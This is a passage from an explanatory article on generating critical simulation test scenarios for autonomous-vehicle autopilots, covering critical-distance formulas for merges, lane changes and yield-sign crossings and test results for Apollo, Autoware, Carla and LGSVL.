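# Generating critical test scenarios for autonomous vehicles at merges, lane changes and intersections

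## What a critical test scenario is and why random driving rarely produces one

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes. This software, called the autopilot, may consist of separate modules for detecting objects, planning a path and controlling the vehicle, or of a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Developers and regulators want evidence that an autopilot copes with other traffic before it carries passengers. Much of that evidence comes from simulation, where collisions injure nobody.

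A critical test scenario is a traffic situation, simulated or staged on a test track, that puts a vehicle close to the limit of what it can handle safely. Ordinary driving produces few of these, so researchers write programs to generate them. Three everyday situations are enough to show how this works. In each, the vehicle under test, called the ego vehicle, has to stop or wait unless it can go ahead safely.

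- Merging: the ego vehicle comes down a slip road to a yield sign while a van approaches in the lane it has to join.
- Changing lanes: the ego vehicle is behind a slow lorry, and a faster car is coming up from behind in the next lane.
- Crossing without signals: the ego vehicle stands at a yield sign on a side street and has to get across a main road before the next car arrives.

The van, the faster car and the car on the main road are all arriving vehicles, meaning that they have priority over the ego vehicle. A front vehicle is already on the ego vehicle's route beyond the merging point or intersection, where it may leave too little room for the ego vehicle. The critical zone is the stretch of the ego vehicle's route where it can collide with an arriving vehicle. At a merge, this zone is a single point. The autopilot can hold the ego vehicle back before the critical zone (caution) or drive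 it through (progress), and most of the failures worth finding happen around the switch between caution and progress.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that a long journey is a sequence of such pieces (overtaking, for instance, is two lane changes), so an autopilot that drives each piece safely will drive the whole route safely. The argument assumes that everyone else obeys the traffic rules, so it concerns who is responsible for accidents more than whether they will happen.

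### The parts of a simulation test

Li and colleagues describe a set-up in which three programs test an autopilot. A test case generator picks the configuration, which consists of every vehicle's starting position, starting speed and route. The simulator holds a detailed map and moves the traffic forward in small time steps. At each step it sends the autopilot a description of the surroundings, the autopilot returns a new speed and position, and the simulator updates the scene. When the run ends, a checking program called the oracle checks the recorded positions and speeds against a set of safety rules and classifies the run as safe caution, safe progress, a rule violation or an accident.

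If the oracle's rules cover only collisions, an autopilot that never pulls away from the yield sign gets a perfect score.

The tester can fix the other vehicles' movements in advance, which makes a run easy to set up and repeat, or let them react to the ego vehicle. A vehicle with fixed movements will not brake in response to others, so this approach is fair only where that vehicle has priority anyway. The configuration and the movement or control of the other vehicles together make up the test case. Strictly, the scenario is what happens once the autopilot responds to the test case, though the literature often uses "scenario" for both.

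It also uses "scenario" at several levels of detail. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the terms that most later work has adopted. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, for instance that a car is driving behind a truck in the right-hand lane of a curving motorway. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as the lane width, the radius of the curve and the positions of the two vehicles, and gives each a range. It can also set conditions, for example that the truck must be ahead of the car. A concrete scenario has one fixed value for each parameter, and only a concrete scenario can be run. In a small example from *SceML* (2021), a tool for drawing scenarios, the ego vehicle turns right while a bicycle crosses the street. The logical version gives the ego vehicle a speed of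 1.0 to 2.0 metres per second and the bicycle 0.8 to 1.2, and a concrete version sets them at 1.3 and 1.0.

One logical scenario therefore stands for an unlimited number of concrete ones. Generating critical tests means choosing well among them.

### Easy, critical and impossible tests

Suppose a tester varies one distance in a logical scenario and keeps everything else fixed. The verdict is "safe" over part of the range and "accident" over another part. The boundary is the set of parameter values where the verdict changes. With one parameter it is a point, with two it is usually a curve, and with more it is a surface that is hard to draw.

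This boundary is specific to one autopilot. There is also a separate physical limit, beyond which no braking or steering could prevent a collision. *SaFeR* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic, maps that limit around the ego vehicle for given speeds. The region where a collision is unavoidable extends further along the direction of travel than across it, because cars need distance to brake and cannot slide sideways.

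A critical test scenario is one that an autopilot fails even though it is physically solvable, meaning that the ego vehicle has at least one safe course of action given its braking and acceleration. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the region of such scenarios the boundary band. It lies between the point where the autopilot starts to fail and the physical limit, beyond which even an ideal autopilot would fail. Tests in this band are the ones that expose the autopilot's faults, because it passes the easy tests and no autopilot could pass the impossible ones.

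A test that every autopilot fails cannot show which ones are better. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with traffic on both sides so that it cannot swerve, when a car doing 10 metres per second pulls into its lane 5 metres ahead. Suppose also that the autopilot instantly brakes at 6.5 metres per second squared, the rate that *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), another generator of collision tests, assumes when it separates avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones. The ego vehicle still closes 10² / (2 × 6.5) = 7.7 metres on the other car before their speeds match, so it crashes however good the autopilot is. If the car pulls in 15 metres ahead instead, the autopilot has about 0.7 seconds to start braking, and whether it avoids a collision depends on how it was built.

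Generators that search only for collisions produce many accidents of little use, because the other vehicles are often at fault. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) collects counts from earlier studies. One method, which placed the other vehicles at random and had them drive at constant speed, produced 1,109 accidents, all of them the other vehicles' fault. AV-Fuzzer, which alters the manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles until something goes wrong, reported 192 accidents, and a manual review attributed 151 of them to those vehicles.

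A careful driver avoids many accidents that somebody else would have caused, so a collision can be another driver's fault and still be avoidable. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured avoidability more directly by replaying each collision with the other vehicle's path unchanged and a model of a careful, competent driver controlling the ego vehicle's speed. The model avoided only 7.3, 21.1 and 44.8 per cent of the collisions produced by three existing generators, but 88.7 per cent of those produced by the paper's own generator, which was built with this criterion in mind.

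These percentages depend on the choice of reference model. Two alternative models put the last figure at 79.7 and 97.1 per cent. All of the models respond only by braking, so a collision that a driver could have steered around may count as unavoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* uses a cruder rule, based on the last two seconds before impact plus a safety margin of 1.5 metres, and presents these numbers as heuristic choices with no external standard behind them. Although the line between solvable and impossible is sharp in theory, in practice it depends on assumptions about brakes and reaction times, which a test report ought to state.

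A test can also be too easy to reveal a fault. Li and colleagues give the example of a green light placed so that the ego vehicle reaches it and drives through without changing speed. The vehicle passes the test, but so would one whose autopilot ignores traffic lights altogether.

In a simple merge example, the ego vehicle and an arriving vehicle drive towards the merging point at the same constant speed, and they can collide only if both are within 5 metres of it at the same time. An autopilot that never brakes will therefore have an accident only if the two vehicles' starting distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If a tester draws both distances at random from a 200-metre stretch, this happens in just under 10 per cent of runs, so the autopilot would pass about nine merges out of ten.

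Li and colleagues conclude that a test should count only if the ego vehicle would fail it by keeping its speed. That seems right for tests the autopilot passes, but it is too strict for tests it fails, because an autopilot that crashes on an easy test or stops for no reason at an empty junction has a serious defect.

### Time to collision

To steer a search towards the boundary, a program needs some number that tells it how dangerous a run was even when nothing collided. The simplest is time to collision, which goes back to Hayward's work on traffic conflicts in the 1970s. For one vehicle following another,

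time to collision = gap between the vehicles / closing speed

where the closing speed is the speed of the rear vehicle minus that of the one ahead. If the ego vehicle does 20 metres per second, the car in front does 14 and the gap is 30 metres, the time to collision is 30 / 6 = 5 seconds. Low values mean danger, and many generators simply look for the runs in which the value drops lowest.

The time-to-collision formula assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed, so it can make a dangerous situation look safe. If an ego vehicle follows 5 metres behind another and both travel at 30 metres per second, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, even though light braking by the driver ahead could cause a crash.

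The measure works less well at intersections. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of such danger measures, points out that the value is infinite in many intersection scenes, because a simple prediction rarely puts two crossing vehicles in exactly the same place at the same moment. Two cars that miss each other by a third of a second get the same value as two that never come close. For crossings, analysts often use post-encroachment time instead, which is the interval between one vehicle leaving the shared area and the other entering it, but it can be measured only after the event.

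Westhofen and colleagues also warn that the result must be judged against what the vehicle can do. At a time to collision of 2 seconds and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the gap is 10 metres, and the ego vehicle can avoid the car ahead by braking at 1.25 metres per second squared, which passengers would hardly notice. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the gap is 60 metres and the necessary braking is 7.5 metres per second squared, more than the 6.5 in the cut-in example. A search that only minimises time to collision therefore cannot distinguish an easy test from an impossible one.

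### Too many combinations, too few critical miles

The obvious alternative to searching is to test every combination of parameter values. A merge, for example, can be described by five parameters: the distance and speed of both the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle, and the distance of the front vehicle. With 20 values for each, one road layout requires 20⁵, or 3.2 million, runs. At a minute per run, a single computer would need about six years. A sixth parameter raises the count to 64 million. Even this grid is coarse, because 20 values spread over 200 metres are more than 10 metres apart, so a band of failures 3 metres wide can easily lie between two neighbouring values and be missed.

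In practice, testers run a small fraction of such a grid. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested encounters with pedestrians and cyclists using five parameters with 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, which give 15,120 combinations. They ran somewhat more than 1,000 tests, so at least nine in ten of the combinations were probably never tested. They reported 100 per cent coverage of the parameter space because their definition requires only that each value of each parameter occur at least once.

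Choosing scenarios at random does not solve this problem. If an autopilot fails in only one cell of the 3.2-million-cell grid, random draws hit that cell once in 3.2 million runs on average. Real defects may well fill more cells, but in their 2024 experiments Li and colleagues found that the failures of four open-source autopilots depended on finely tuned relative positions and speeds. They judged that random simulation would have had difficulty finding these failures. Random runs also repeat the same accidents. Of 330 scenarios from DoppelTest, a generator in which every vehicle runs the autopilot under test, 52 ended in accidents, and according to the 2025 paper only 4 of those were distinct.

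Public roads are an even poorer source of critical scenarios than random draws, because human drivers keep their distance and slow down early, so the tight gaps that would test an autopilot come up far less often. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) describe the events of interest as so infrequent that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in 100 million miles. Li and colleagues cite a requirement of more than 11 billion miles to demonstrate safety with ordinary statistical confidence. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need fifty years to cover that distance, and its software would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

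Recordings of human driving help somewhat. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects test cases from a very large collection of these recordings, aiming for a set that is typical of real traffic and also includes high-risk cases. But selection alone cannot supply a gap or speed that isn't in the recordings.

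## Calculating the hardest solvable merge, lane change and yield-sign crossing

A tester who knows how quickly a vehicle brakes and accelerates can calculate critical gaps with simple mechanics instead of looking for them in recordings. Critical configuration testing (CCTest), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 and tried on four autopilots built from separate modules, works this way. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) then applied it to four neural-network autopilots in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*. For a given starting speed and position of the ego vehicle, CCTest calculates the smallest distances to the arriving vehicle and to the front vehicle at which the ego vehicle can safely go ahead. The tests use distances around these two critical values.

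In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) prove that an autopilot that drives safely on each piece of a route is safe on the whole route. The theorem covers three types of configuration (open road, merge and crossing) and requires the transitions between them to meet some simple conditions. It applies to autopilots with a separate control policy for each type. For any other autopilot, it is a good reason to concentrate on these situations but doesn't guarantee a safe route. CCTest leaves out the open road, where the driving decisions are easier.

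### Three functions for braking and accelerating

CCTest does not model the engine, tyres or brakes. It describes a vehicle by three functions:

- B(v) is the distance the vehicle needs to brake from speed v to a standstill.
- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached at the end of that distance.

The braking function comes from earlier work on coordinating vehicles. In *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), a vehicle that can stop within the free space ahead of it may adjust its speed as long as it stays within that space. CCTest needs the other two functions because the ego vehicle can also go ahead, and the tester has to know how long that takes and how fast the vehicle is going at the end.

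Some autopilots have published limits from which a tester can calculate the hardest solvable case for all three manoeuvres. Apollo, an open-source autopilot from the Chinese company Baidu, brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared and accelerates at no more than 2. It also limits how quickly these rates change, so braking builds up by 4 metres per second squared each second and eases off by 2. A stop from 15 metres per second (54 km/h) therefore has three stages. In the first 1.5 seconds, braking rises to its maximum while the vehicle travels 20.3 metres and slows to 10.5 metres per second. The vehicle then travels 2.4 metres during a quarter of a second at full braking, and a final 9.0 metres as the brakes ease off over 3 seconds. The total stopping distance, B(15), is 31.7 metres.

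In general, if b(t) is the braking rate at time t and T is the moment at which the vehicle stops,

speed(t) = v − ∫₀ᵗ b(s) ds

B(v) = ∫₀ᵀ speed(t) dt

The same calculation with acceleration added instead of braking subtracted gives AT and AV.

The Carla driving simulator's built-in autopilot and the neural networks have no published rates, so Li and colleagues measured their braking and acceleration. To find B(v), they placed an obstacle ahead of a vehicle travelling at speed v and moved it further away on each run until the vehicle stopped without hitting it. For AT and AV, they let the vehicle accelerate on an empty road and recorded its time and speed at the chosen distance. The braking measurement works only if every distance beyond the first safe one is also safe.

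Both methods describe how the autopilot drives the car, which can differ a good deal from what the car could do. A car that immediately brakes at a constant 6 metres per second squared stops from 15 metres per second in 18.8 metres, while Apollo takes 31.7. In Li and colleagues' measurements, MILE, one of the neural networks, accelerated from a standstill to 4.9 metres per second in 0.9 seconds. Few ordinary cars can match that average of 5.4 metres per second squared, so some tests that the calculation treats as solvable for MILE would not be solvable in a real car.

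### The merge

Suppose the ego vehicle is x metres from a merging point and approaching it at speed v. The speed limit on the main road is L. The arriving distance is the distance from the arriving vehicle to the merging point, and the front distance is how far past that point the front vehicle stands.

To hold back safely, the ego vehicle must be able to stop before the merging point:

B(v) ≤ x

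Li and colleagues start their runs with x equal to B(v), the last position from which the vehicle can begin braking and still stop in time. The autopilot must choose there whether to stop, and stopping is always safe.

If the ego vehicle goes ahead, it needs AT(v, x) seconds to reach the merging point. An arriving vehicle at the speed limit covers L × AT(v, x) metres in that time. The two vehicles will then share a lane, and the ego vehicle may have to stop for the front vehicle, so the arriving vehicle needs enough room left to stop as well:

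arriving distance ≥ L × AT(v, x) + B(L)

The ego vehicle reaches the merging point at speed AV(v, x). If the front vehicle is standing still, the ego vehicle has to be able to stop behind it:

front distance ≥ B(AV(v, x))

The critical values are the distances at which "≥" becomes "=".

If Apollo is travelling at 15 metres per second and is 31.7 metres from the merging point, at full acceleration it gets there in about 1.97 seconds and reaches about 17.4 metres per second. The main road has a limit of 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second). At that speed, the arriving vehicle travels 22.2 × 1.97 = 43.8 metres in the meantime and needs B(22.2) = 59.5 metres to stop. The critical arriving distance is therefore 43.8 + 59.5 = 103.3 metres. The critical front distance is B(17.4) = 40.1 metres.

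The calculation uses Apollo's braking function for both the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle. This suits a simulation in which the same autopilot drives both, but a loaded lorry would need more than 59.5 metres to stop. Li and colleagues exclude starting positions where the arriving vehicle is less than 59.5 metres from the stationary front vehicle, because it may then crash whatever the ego vehicle does.

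The condition still applies when the ego vehicle can see no arriving vehicle, because CCTest assumes that one is just out of sight, driving at the speed limit. If a hedge hides the main road beyond 80 metres, Apollo at 15 metres per second would have to hold back, because an unseen vehicle could be closer than 103.3 metres.

The papers do not all use the same formula for the merge. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues use a single condition, without B(L), for both merges and crossings. Leaving out B(L) lowers the critical arriving distance in the Apollo example to 43.8 metres. At that distance both vehicles reach the merging point at the same moment, with the arriving vehicle almost 5 metres per second faster, so they collide. The other two papers use the longer formula, which is correct for a merge.

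### The lane change

Before a lane change, the ego vehicle follows a slower or stationary vehicle and must be able to stop behind it. Li and colleagues assume that it then moves across at constant speed and needs 13.5 metres of road to reach the next lane. This takes 13.5 / v seconds, so the conditions become:

arriving distance ≥ L × 13.5 / v + B(L)

front distance ≥ B(v)

At 10 metres per second, the move takes 1.35 seconds. The arriving vehicle covers 30.0 metres in that time and again needs 59.5 metres to stop, for a total of 89.5 metres (Li and colleagues list 89.6 because of rounding). The critical front distance is B(10), or 17.2 metres.

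The 13.5 metres stay the same at every speed. At 20 metres per second, the ego vehicle therefore has 0.68 seconds to reach the next lane, and the critical arriving distance is 74.5 metres. If the ego vehicle took 2 seconds, the arriving vehicle would need 44.4 + 59.5 = 103.9 metres. The calculated value for fast lane changes therefore depends on the assumption that a car can move across so quickly.

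### The yield-sign crossing

At a crossing, the critical zone has a length, which the 2024 experiments set at 24 metres. The ego vehicle must cover its x metres to the zone and then the zone itself before the arriving vehicle gets there:

arriving distance ≥ L × AT(v, x + 24)

front distance ≥ B(AV(v, x + 24))

Here the arriving distance ends at the edge of the zone and the front distance begins at the far side. B(L) drops out because the two routes separate again, so once the ego vehicle has left the zone, the arriving vehicle can drive through at full speed without ever having to stop behind it.

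Starting at 15 metres per second, Apollo needs about 3.2 seconds to travel 31.7 + 24 = 55.7 metres. The critical arriving distance is 71.5 metres, and the critical front distance is 49.8 metres. Li and colleagues also test crossings with traffic lights, where time limits that depend on how long the light stays yellow replace the condition on the arriving vehicle.

Each cell in the table below gives Apollo's critical values in metres, with the arriving distance first and the front distance second.

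| Ego vehicle's starting speed | Merge | Lane change | Yield-sign crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 59.5 / 0 | not tested | 120.0 / 15.4 |
| 5 m/s | 84.1 / 7.6 | 119.6 / 6.1 | 84.8 / 20.2 |
| 10 m/s | 95.1 / 21.8 | 89.6 / 17.2 | 73.9 / 32.2 |
| 15 m/s | 103.3 / 40.1 | 79.5 / 31.7 | 71.5 / 49.8 |
| 20 m/s | not tested | 74.5 / 50.0 | not tested |

A faster ego vehicle needs a larger gap at the merge and a smaller one at the crossing. At the merge, a faster vehicle also starts further back, so it takes longer to arrive. At the crossing, the slow start matters more, because a vehicle takes 5.4 seconds to clear 24 metres from a standstill.

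The value for a merge from a standstill looks too small. The formula places the waiting vehicle exactly at the merging point, so AT is zero and the value includes only the 59.5 metres for braking. A real vehicle needs time to pull out, and an arriving driver can react only once the merge has begun.

The crossing values contain no safety margin either. At exactly 71.5 metres, the arriving vehicle enters the zone at 80 km/h as the ego vehicle leaves it, so the post-encroachment time is zero. The formulas also omit vehicle length. Unless the 24 metres already allow for it, a 4.5-metre car needs roughly another quarter of a second to clear the zone completely, and the arriving vehicle covers about 5 metres in that time.

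The values also depend on the autopilot. Autoware, another open-source autopilot, accelerates at no more than 1 metre per second squared, half of Apollo's limit. From a standstill it takes about 7.4 seconds to clear the crossing, so its critical arriving distance is about 165 metres, compared with 120 for Apollo. Adjusting the distance to each autopilot is fair if the purpose is to find mistakes, since nobody can blame an autopilot for failing to do what its settings rule out. But an autopilot that accelerates slowly gets an easier test, so two autopilots that both pass at their own critical values have not passed the same test.

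### Why one hard test should stand for many easier ones

The formulas assume that the arriving vehicle drives at exactly the speed limit and the front vehicle stands still. In other test cases, the arriving vehicle could vary its speed in many ways, but Li and colleagues argue that a tester can ignore nearly all of these cases.

The argument compares two test cases in which the ego vehicle starts from the same position at the same speed. In the harder case, the arriving vehicle is always at least as close and at least as fast as in the other, and the front vehicle is always at least as close and at least as slow. Anything the ego vehicle can safely do in the harder case is therefore also safe in the easier one. A law-abiding arriving vehicle drives no faster than the speed limit, and a front vehicle that doesn't reverse has a speed of at least zero. For given starting distances, the hardest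 case therefore has the arriving vehicle driving at the speed limit and the front vehicle standing still. This reduces a test case to four numbers: the ego vehicle's distance and speed, the arriving vehicle's distance and the front vehicle's distance.

The argument holds only if the ego vehicle goes first. Suppose it drives towards a crossing at a steady 15 metres per second from 31.7 metres away, while the arriving vehicle is 10 metres from the critical zone and needs another 24 metres to get through it. The arriving vehicle leaves after about 1.5 seconds, and the ego vehicle enters safely behind it after 2.1. If the arriving vehicle starts 60 metres away instead, it enters after 2.7 seconds, when the ego vehicle is still inside, so the larger distance makes the same behaviour dangerous. CCTest avoids this problem by counting a run as progress only if the ego vehicle reaches the critical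 zone before the arriving vehicle.

Some pairs of tests cannot be ranked by difficulty. A merge with an arriving distance of 120 metres and a front distance of 60 metres is easier than one with 103.3 and 40.1. But a merge with 120 and 45 is neither easier nor harder than one with 110 and 60, because its arriving distance is longer and its front distance is shorter.

So far the argument covers only what the ego vehicle could do. To extend it to what the autopilot does, Li and colleagues have to assume that the autopilot is rational, meaning that if it passes a harder test, it also passes every easier one. They take the idea from work on artificial intelligence by Allen Newell and others, in which a rational system that knows how to reach its goal acts on that knowledge. An autopilot that merges safely at the critical values has shown that it can, so it should merge at least as safely when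 it has more room.

If that assumption holds, the tester can skip many runs. Testing every combination of 20 arriving distances and 20 front distances takes 400 runs for each starting state of the ego vehicle. If half the distances on each list are at or above the critical value, one passed test at the critical values covers 100 of those runs. In practice, the tester also tries distances on either side because nobody knows the critical values exactly.

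An autopilot can be irrational in two ways. It may have an accident in an easier test, or wait at the yield sign even though it went ahead safely with less room. Waiting is harmless in a single run, but it shows that the autopilot does not consistently base its decision on the available space. Li and colleagues found that five of the eight autopilots they tested were not rational, so a pass at the critical values is weaker evidence than the theory suggests.

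The assumption that the arriving vehicle obeys the speed limit also matters, because real drivers speed. If the arriving vehicle in the Apollo merge travels at 100 km/h instead of 80, the critical distance rises from 103.3 metres to about 142. An autopilot that merges 110 metres in front of a speeding driver may therefore cause a crash even though the merge meets CCTest's standard.

### Safe progress below the critical values

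The critical values are only an approximate boundary between solvable and impossible tests, because they are based on worst-case behavior by the arriving vehicle and full acceleration by the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that relaxing either assumption can make a smaller distance safe.

In the merge at 15 metres per second, the arriving vehicle travels 43.8 of the 103.3 metres before its driver brakes. A driver who starts to brake as soon as the ego vehicle sets off can stop within 59.5 metres. In the 2024 experiments, an autopilot controlled the arriving vehicle and often slowed it down, and Apollo merged safely at some arriving distances far below the critical value.

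If the ego vehicle keeps its speed of 15 metres per second instead of accelerating, it needs only 31.7 metres to stop behind the front vehicle, not 40.1. But it then takes 2.11 seconds to reach the merging point, so the arriving vehicle must be at least 106.5 metres away. A merge with an arriving distance of 110 metres and a front distance of 35 metres is therefore solvable, even though the front distance is below its critical value. Each acceleration has its own pair of smallest distances, and together these pairs form a curve or a staircase instead of a single corner.

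*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* therefore goes too far in stating that no safe progress exists if either distance is below its critical value. The arriving distance of 103.3 metres is a true minimum as long as the arriving vehicle keeps to the speed limit and does not brake early, because no other choice gets Apollo to the merging point sooner. The front distance of 40.1 metres is needed only if Apollo accelerates fully. A tester can use the two values to choose which distances to test, but the oracle still has to judge each run by what happened in it, because an autopilot that goes ahead with less room than the formula prescribes may have found another safe way through.

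### When braking distance depends on what came before

B(v) gives a single stopping distance for each speed, which assumes that the distance doesn't depend on how the vehicle reached that speed. This is true for a car that always brakes at the same rate. At a constant 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 33.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. It travels 14.6 metres while slowing to 15 metres per second and another 18.7 metres before it stops. A car that starts braking at 15 metres per second also needs 18.7 metres. Braking distances are additive when the distance needed to slow to a lower speed, plus the stopping distance from that speed, equals the full stopping distance.

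Li and colleagues found that only one of their four modular autopilots, the one built into the LGSVL simulator, brakes additively.

| Autopilot | Distance to stop when braking starts at 15 m/s | Distance left when a stop from 20 m/s has reached 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 31.7 m | 20.4 m |
| Autoware | 29.8 m | 23.6 m |
| Carla | 15.8 m | 13.8 m |

For Apollo, the difference arises because braking builds up gradually. A vehicle that has slowed from 20 to 15 metres per second already has its brakes fully on, while one cruising at 15 metres per second needs 1.5 seconds to reach full braking. The gap can be larger at higher speeds. When Li and colleagues compared stops from 30 and 27.5 metres per second, stopping from 27.5 took 26.0 metres more for Apollo and 22.1 metres more for Autoware if braking began at that speed than if it was already under way from 30.

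This weakens the caution condition, B(v) ≤ x. At 15 metres per second with the yield sign 25 metres ahead, Apollo can stop if it has been braking from 20 metres per second, but not if it has been cruising. Its position and speed are the same in both cases, so the configuration alone does not determine whether it can stop. The calculated values are still valid for CCTest's own runs, which begin with the brakes off.

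On the road, the difference matters most when an autopilot reverses a decision. Suppose Apollo brakes from 20 metres per second for a yield sign, releases the brakes at 15 because a gap seems to be opening, and then rejects the gap as too small. It now needs 31.7 metres to stop but has only 20.4 left. A test in which it braked for the sign without interruption would not have revealed the problem.

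Additive braking is one case of a more general property that Li and colleagues call determinacy. An autopilot has this property if, whenever it passes a manoeuvre from one state, it also passes from every intermediate state. Seven of the eight autopilots lack determinacy for braking, and all eight lack it for acceleration. In one test at a yield-sign crossing, Carla's autopilot started at 5.0 metres per second with the arriving vehicle at its critical distance of 27.6 metres, and crossed safely. Partway through that run, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new run from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated more gently and collided with the arriving vehicle.

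Without determinacy, a tester also has to start separate runs from the intermediate states, which are unlimited in number. Li and colleagues recommend that developers make each new speed depend only on the current state of the vehicle and its surroundings. For an autopilot that brakes gradually, like Apollo's, that state would have to include how hard the vehicle is already braking, which adds another parameter to every test.

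## Sweeping distances and refining intervals: four modular autopilots

The critical values narrow down where an autopilot should switch from caution to progress, but finding where it actually switches requires test runs. In 2024 Li and colleagues tested four modular autopilots: Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0 and the ones built into the Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3 simulators. The ego vehicle started at 0, 5, 10 or 15 metres per second for the merge and the yield-sign crossing, and at 5, 10, 15 or 20 for the lane change. The speed limit for the arriving vehicle was always 80 km/h.

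### The sweep and its cost

For each autopilot, manoeuvre and starting speed, the procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the critical arriving distance and the critical front distance.
2. Vary both distances from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40 metres, add the two critical values to the list, and run every combination.
3. Look for neighbouring points whose verdicts differ, especially where caution gives way to progress.
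4. Run a new test halfway between them, and repeat until the interval is small enough.

In interval refinement, an interval counted as small enough at 5 metres for Apollo and Autoware and at about 0.6 metres for Carla and LGSVL. Li and colleagues considered other vehicles more than 320 metres away too distant to matter.

Suppose that only the arriving distance varies. Testing it at every metre from 0 to 320 takes 321 runs and locates a change in the verdict to within 1 metre. The 40-metre grid takes 9 runs. If the verdict changes once, six more runs, each halving the interval that contains the change, narrow it from 40 metres to about 0.6, for a total of 15 runs.

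When both distances vary, a 1-metre grid takes 321 × 321 = 103,041 runs for a single starting speed. With refinement, the merge, lane change and yield-sign crossing needed about 300 runs on average for each autopilot and starting speed. Refinement might have saved even more runs, but each new arriving distance was run with every front distance on the list, and vice versa.

Halving an interval makes sense only if the same test always gives the same verdict, because otherwise two neighbouring points may differ by chance. By default, none of the four autopilots behaves the same way every time, so Li and colleagues removed the variation. They fixed Carla's random seed and LGSVL's aggression setting, switched off multithreading in Apollo and made Autoware's modules run in a strict order. They then ran each point once. The results therefore describe one of the ways each autopilot can behave, as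 Li and colleagues acknowledge for Autoware.

### Verdict codes and the question of fault

The oracle gives each run one of these codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CS | Safe caution: the ego vehicle lets the arriving vehicle go first |
| PS | Safe progress: the ego vehicle goes first |
| CU, PU | Unsafe caution or unsafe progress: a rule violation without a collision |
| Ae | Accident in which the ego vehicle runs into the arriving vehicle |
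| Aa | Accident in which the arriving vehicle runs into the ego vehicle |
| Fsw | Failure of the autopilot's software |
| Blk | The ego vehicle stops partway and blocks the arriving vehicle |

At the yield-sign crossing, two vehicles must not be in the critical zone at the same time, and the ego vehicle must not stop inside it. "Unsafe caution" usually means that the ego vehicle stopped inside the zone to wait for the arriving vehicle.

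After a collision, the oracle assigns fault to the vehicle whose front end hit the other. This rule is easy to program and sensible for rear-end collisions, but it works badly at merges. In some runs at 10 metres per second, Autoware's ego vehicle drove to the merging point and stopped, leaving the arriving vehicle too little room to brake. The arriving vehicle hit it in the side, so the oracle assigns fault to the arriving vehicle even though it had priority. Of the 781 accidents in the merging tests, 593 were of this type (Aa).

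The rule distorts the totals little, because the autopilot under test drives both vehicles and every accident counts against it. In *CCTest*, a short paper presenting the test program, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that any safety violation must come from a defect in the autopilot, since every vehicle has a safe course of action available. That follows if the braking and acceleration functions are correct, but it doesn't show which of the two copies made the mistake. Using the same autopilot in both vehicles also means that the ego vehicle is never tested against drivers that make decisions differently.

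### An accident band about a metre wide

LGSVL's results at the yield-sign crossing show what refinement can find. The ego vehicle starts at 10 metres per second, and its critical arriving distance is 34.9 metres. With the front vehicle at least 40 metres beyond the crossing, the verdicts are:

| Arriving distance | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 40.0 m | Unsafe caution (CU) |
| 41.9 m | Unsafe caution (CU) |
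| 42.5 m | Accident (Aa) |
| 43.1 m | Unsafe progress (PU) |
| 45.0 m | Unsafe progress (PU) |
| 50.0 m | Safe progress (PS) |
| 80.0 m | Safe progress (PS) |

The original grid had only the points at 40 and 80 metres, and neither produced an accident. Repeatedly halving the interval between them gave 60, 50, 45 and then 42.5 metres, where the arriving vehicle hit the ego vehicle. Four more runs, two on each side, narrowed the accident range to between 41.9 and 43.1 metres. At 80 km/h, the arriving vehicle covers that range in about a twentieth of a second. A tester picking arriving distances at random from the full 320 metres would land in it at most about once in 260 attempts.

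The accident was also avoidable. The arriving vehicle was 42.5 metres away, beyond the critical distance, so the ego vehicle would have cleared the crossing in time at full acceleration.

The search moves up when the midpoint shows caution and down when it shows progress, so halving was bound to close in on this band, which lies between the two. It can miss only a band narrower than the final interval, which was 0.6 metres for Carla and LGSVL but 5 metres for Apollo and Autoware. If Li and colleagues had searched LGSVL as coarsely, they would have stopped after testing 40 and 45 metres and found rule violations but no accident. The accident counts of the four autopilots are therefore not strictly comparable, and Apollo and Autoware may have narrow accident bands that nobody has found.

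### When the verdict changes more than once

Apollo's merge from 15 metres per second is harder to search. With the front vehicle 80 metres past the merging point, the ego vehicle waits at every tested arriving distance up to 60 metres, goes ahead between 65 and 85 metres, waits again between 90 and 155, and goes ahead from 160 onwards. None of these runs ends in an accident, but the pattern is irrational because Apollo merges safely at 65 metres yet waits at 103.3 metres, its critical arriving distance.

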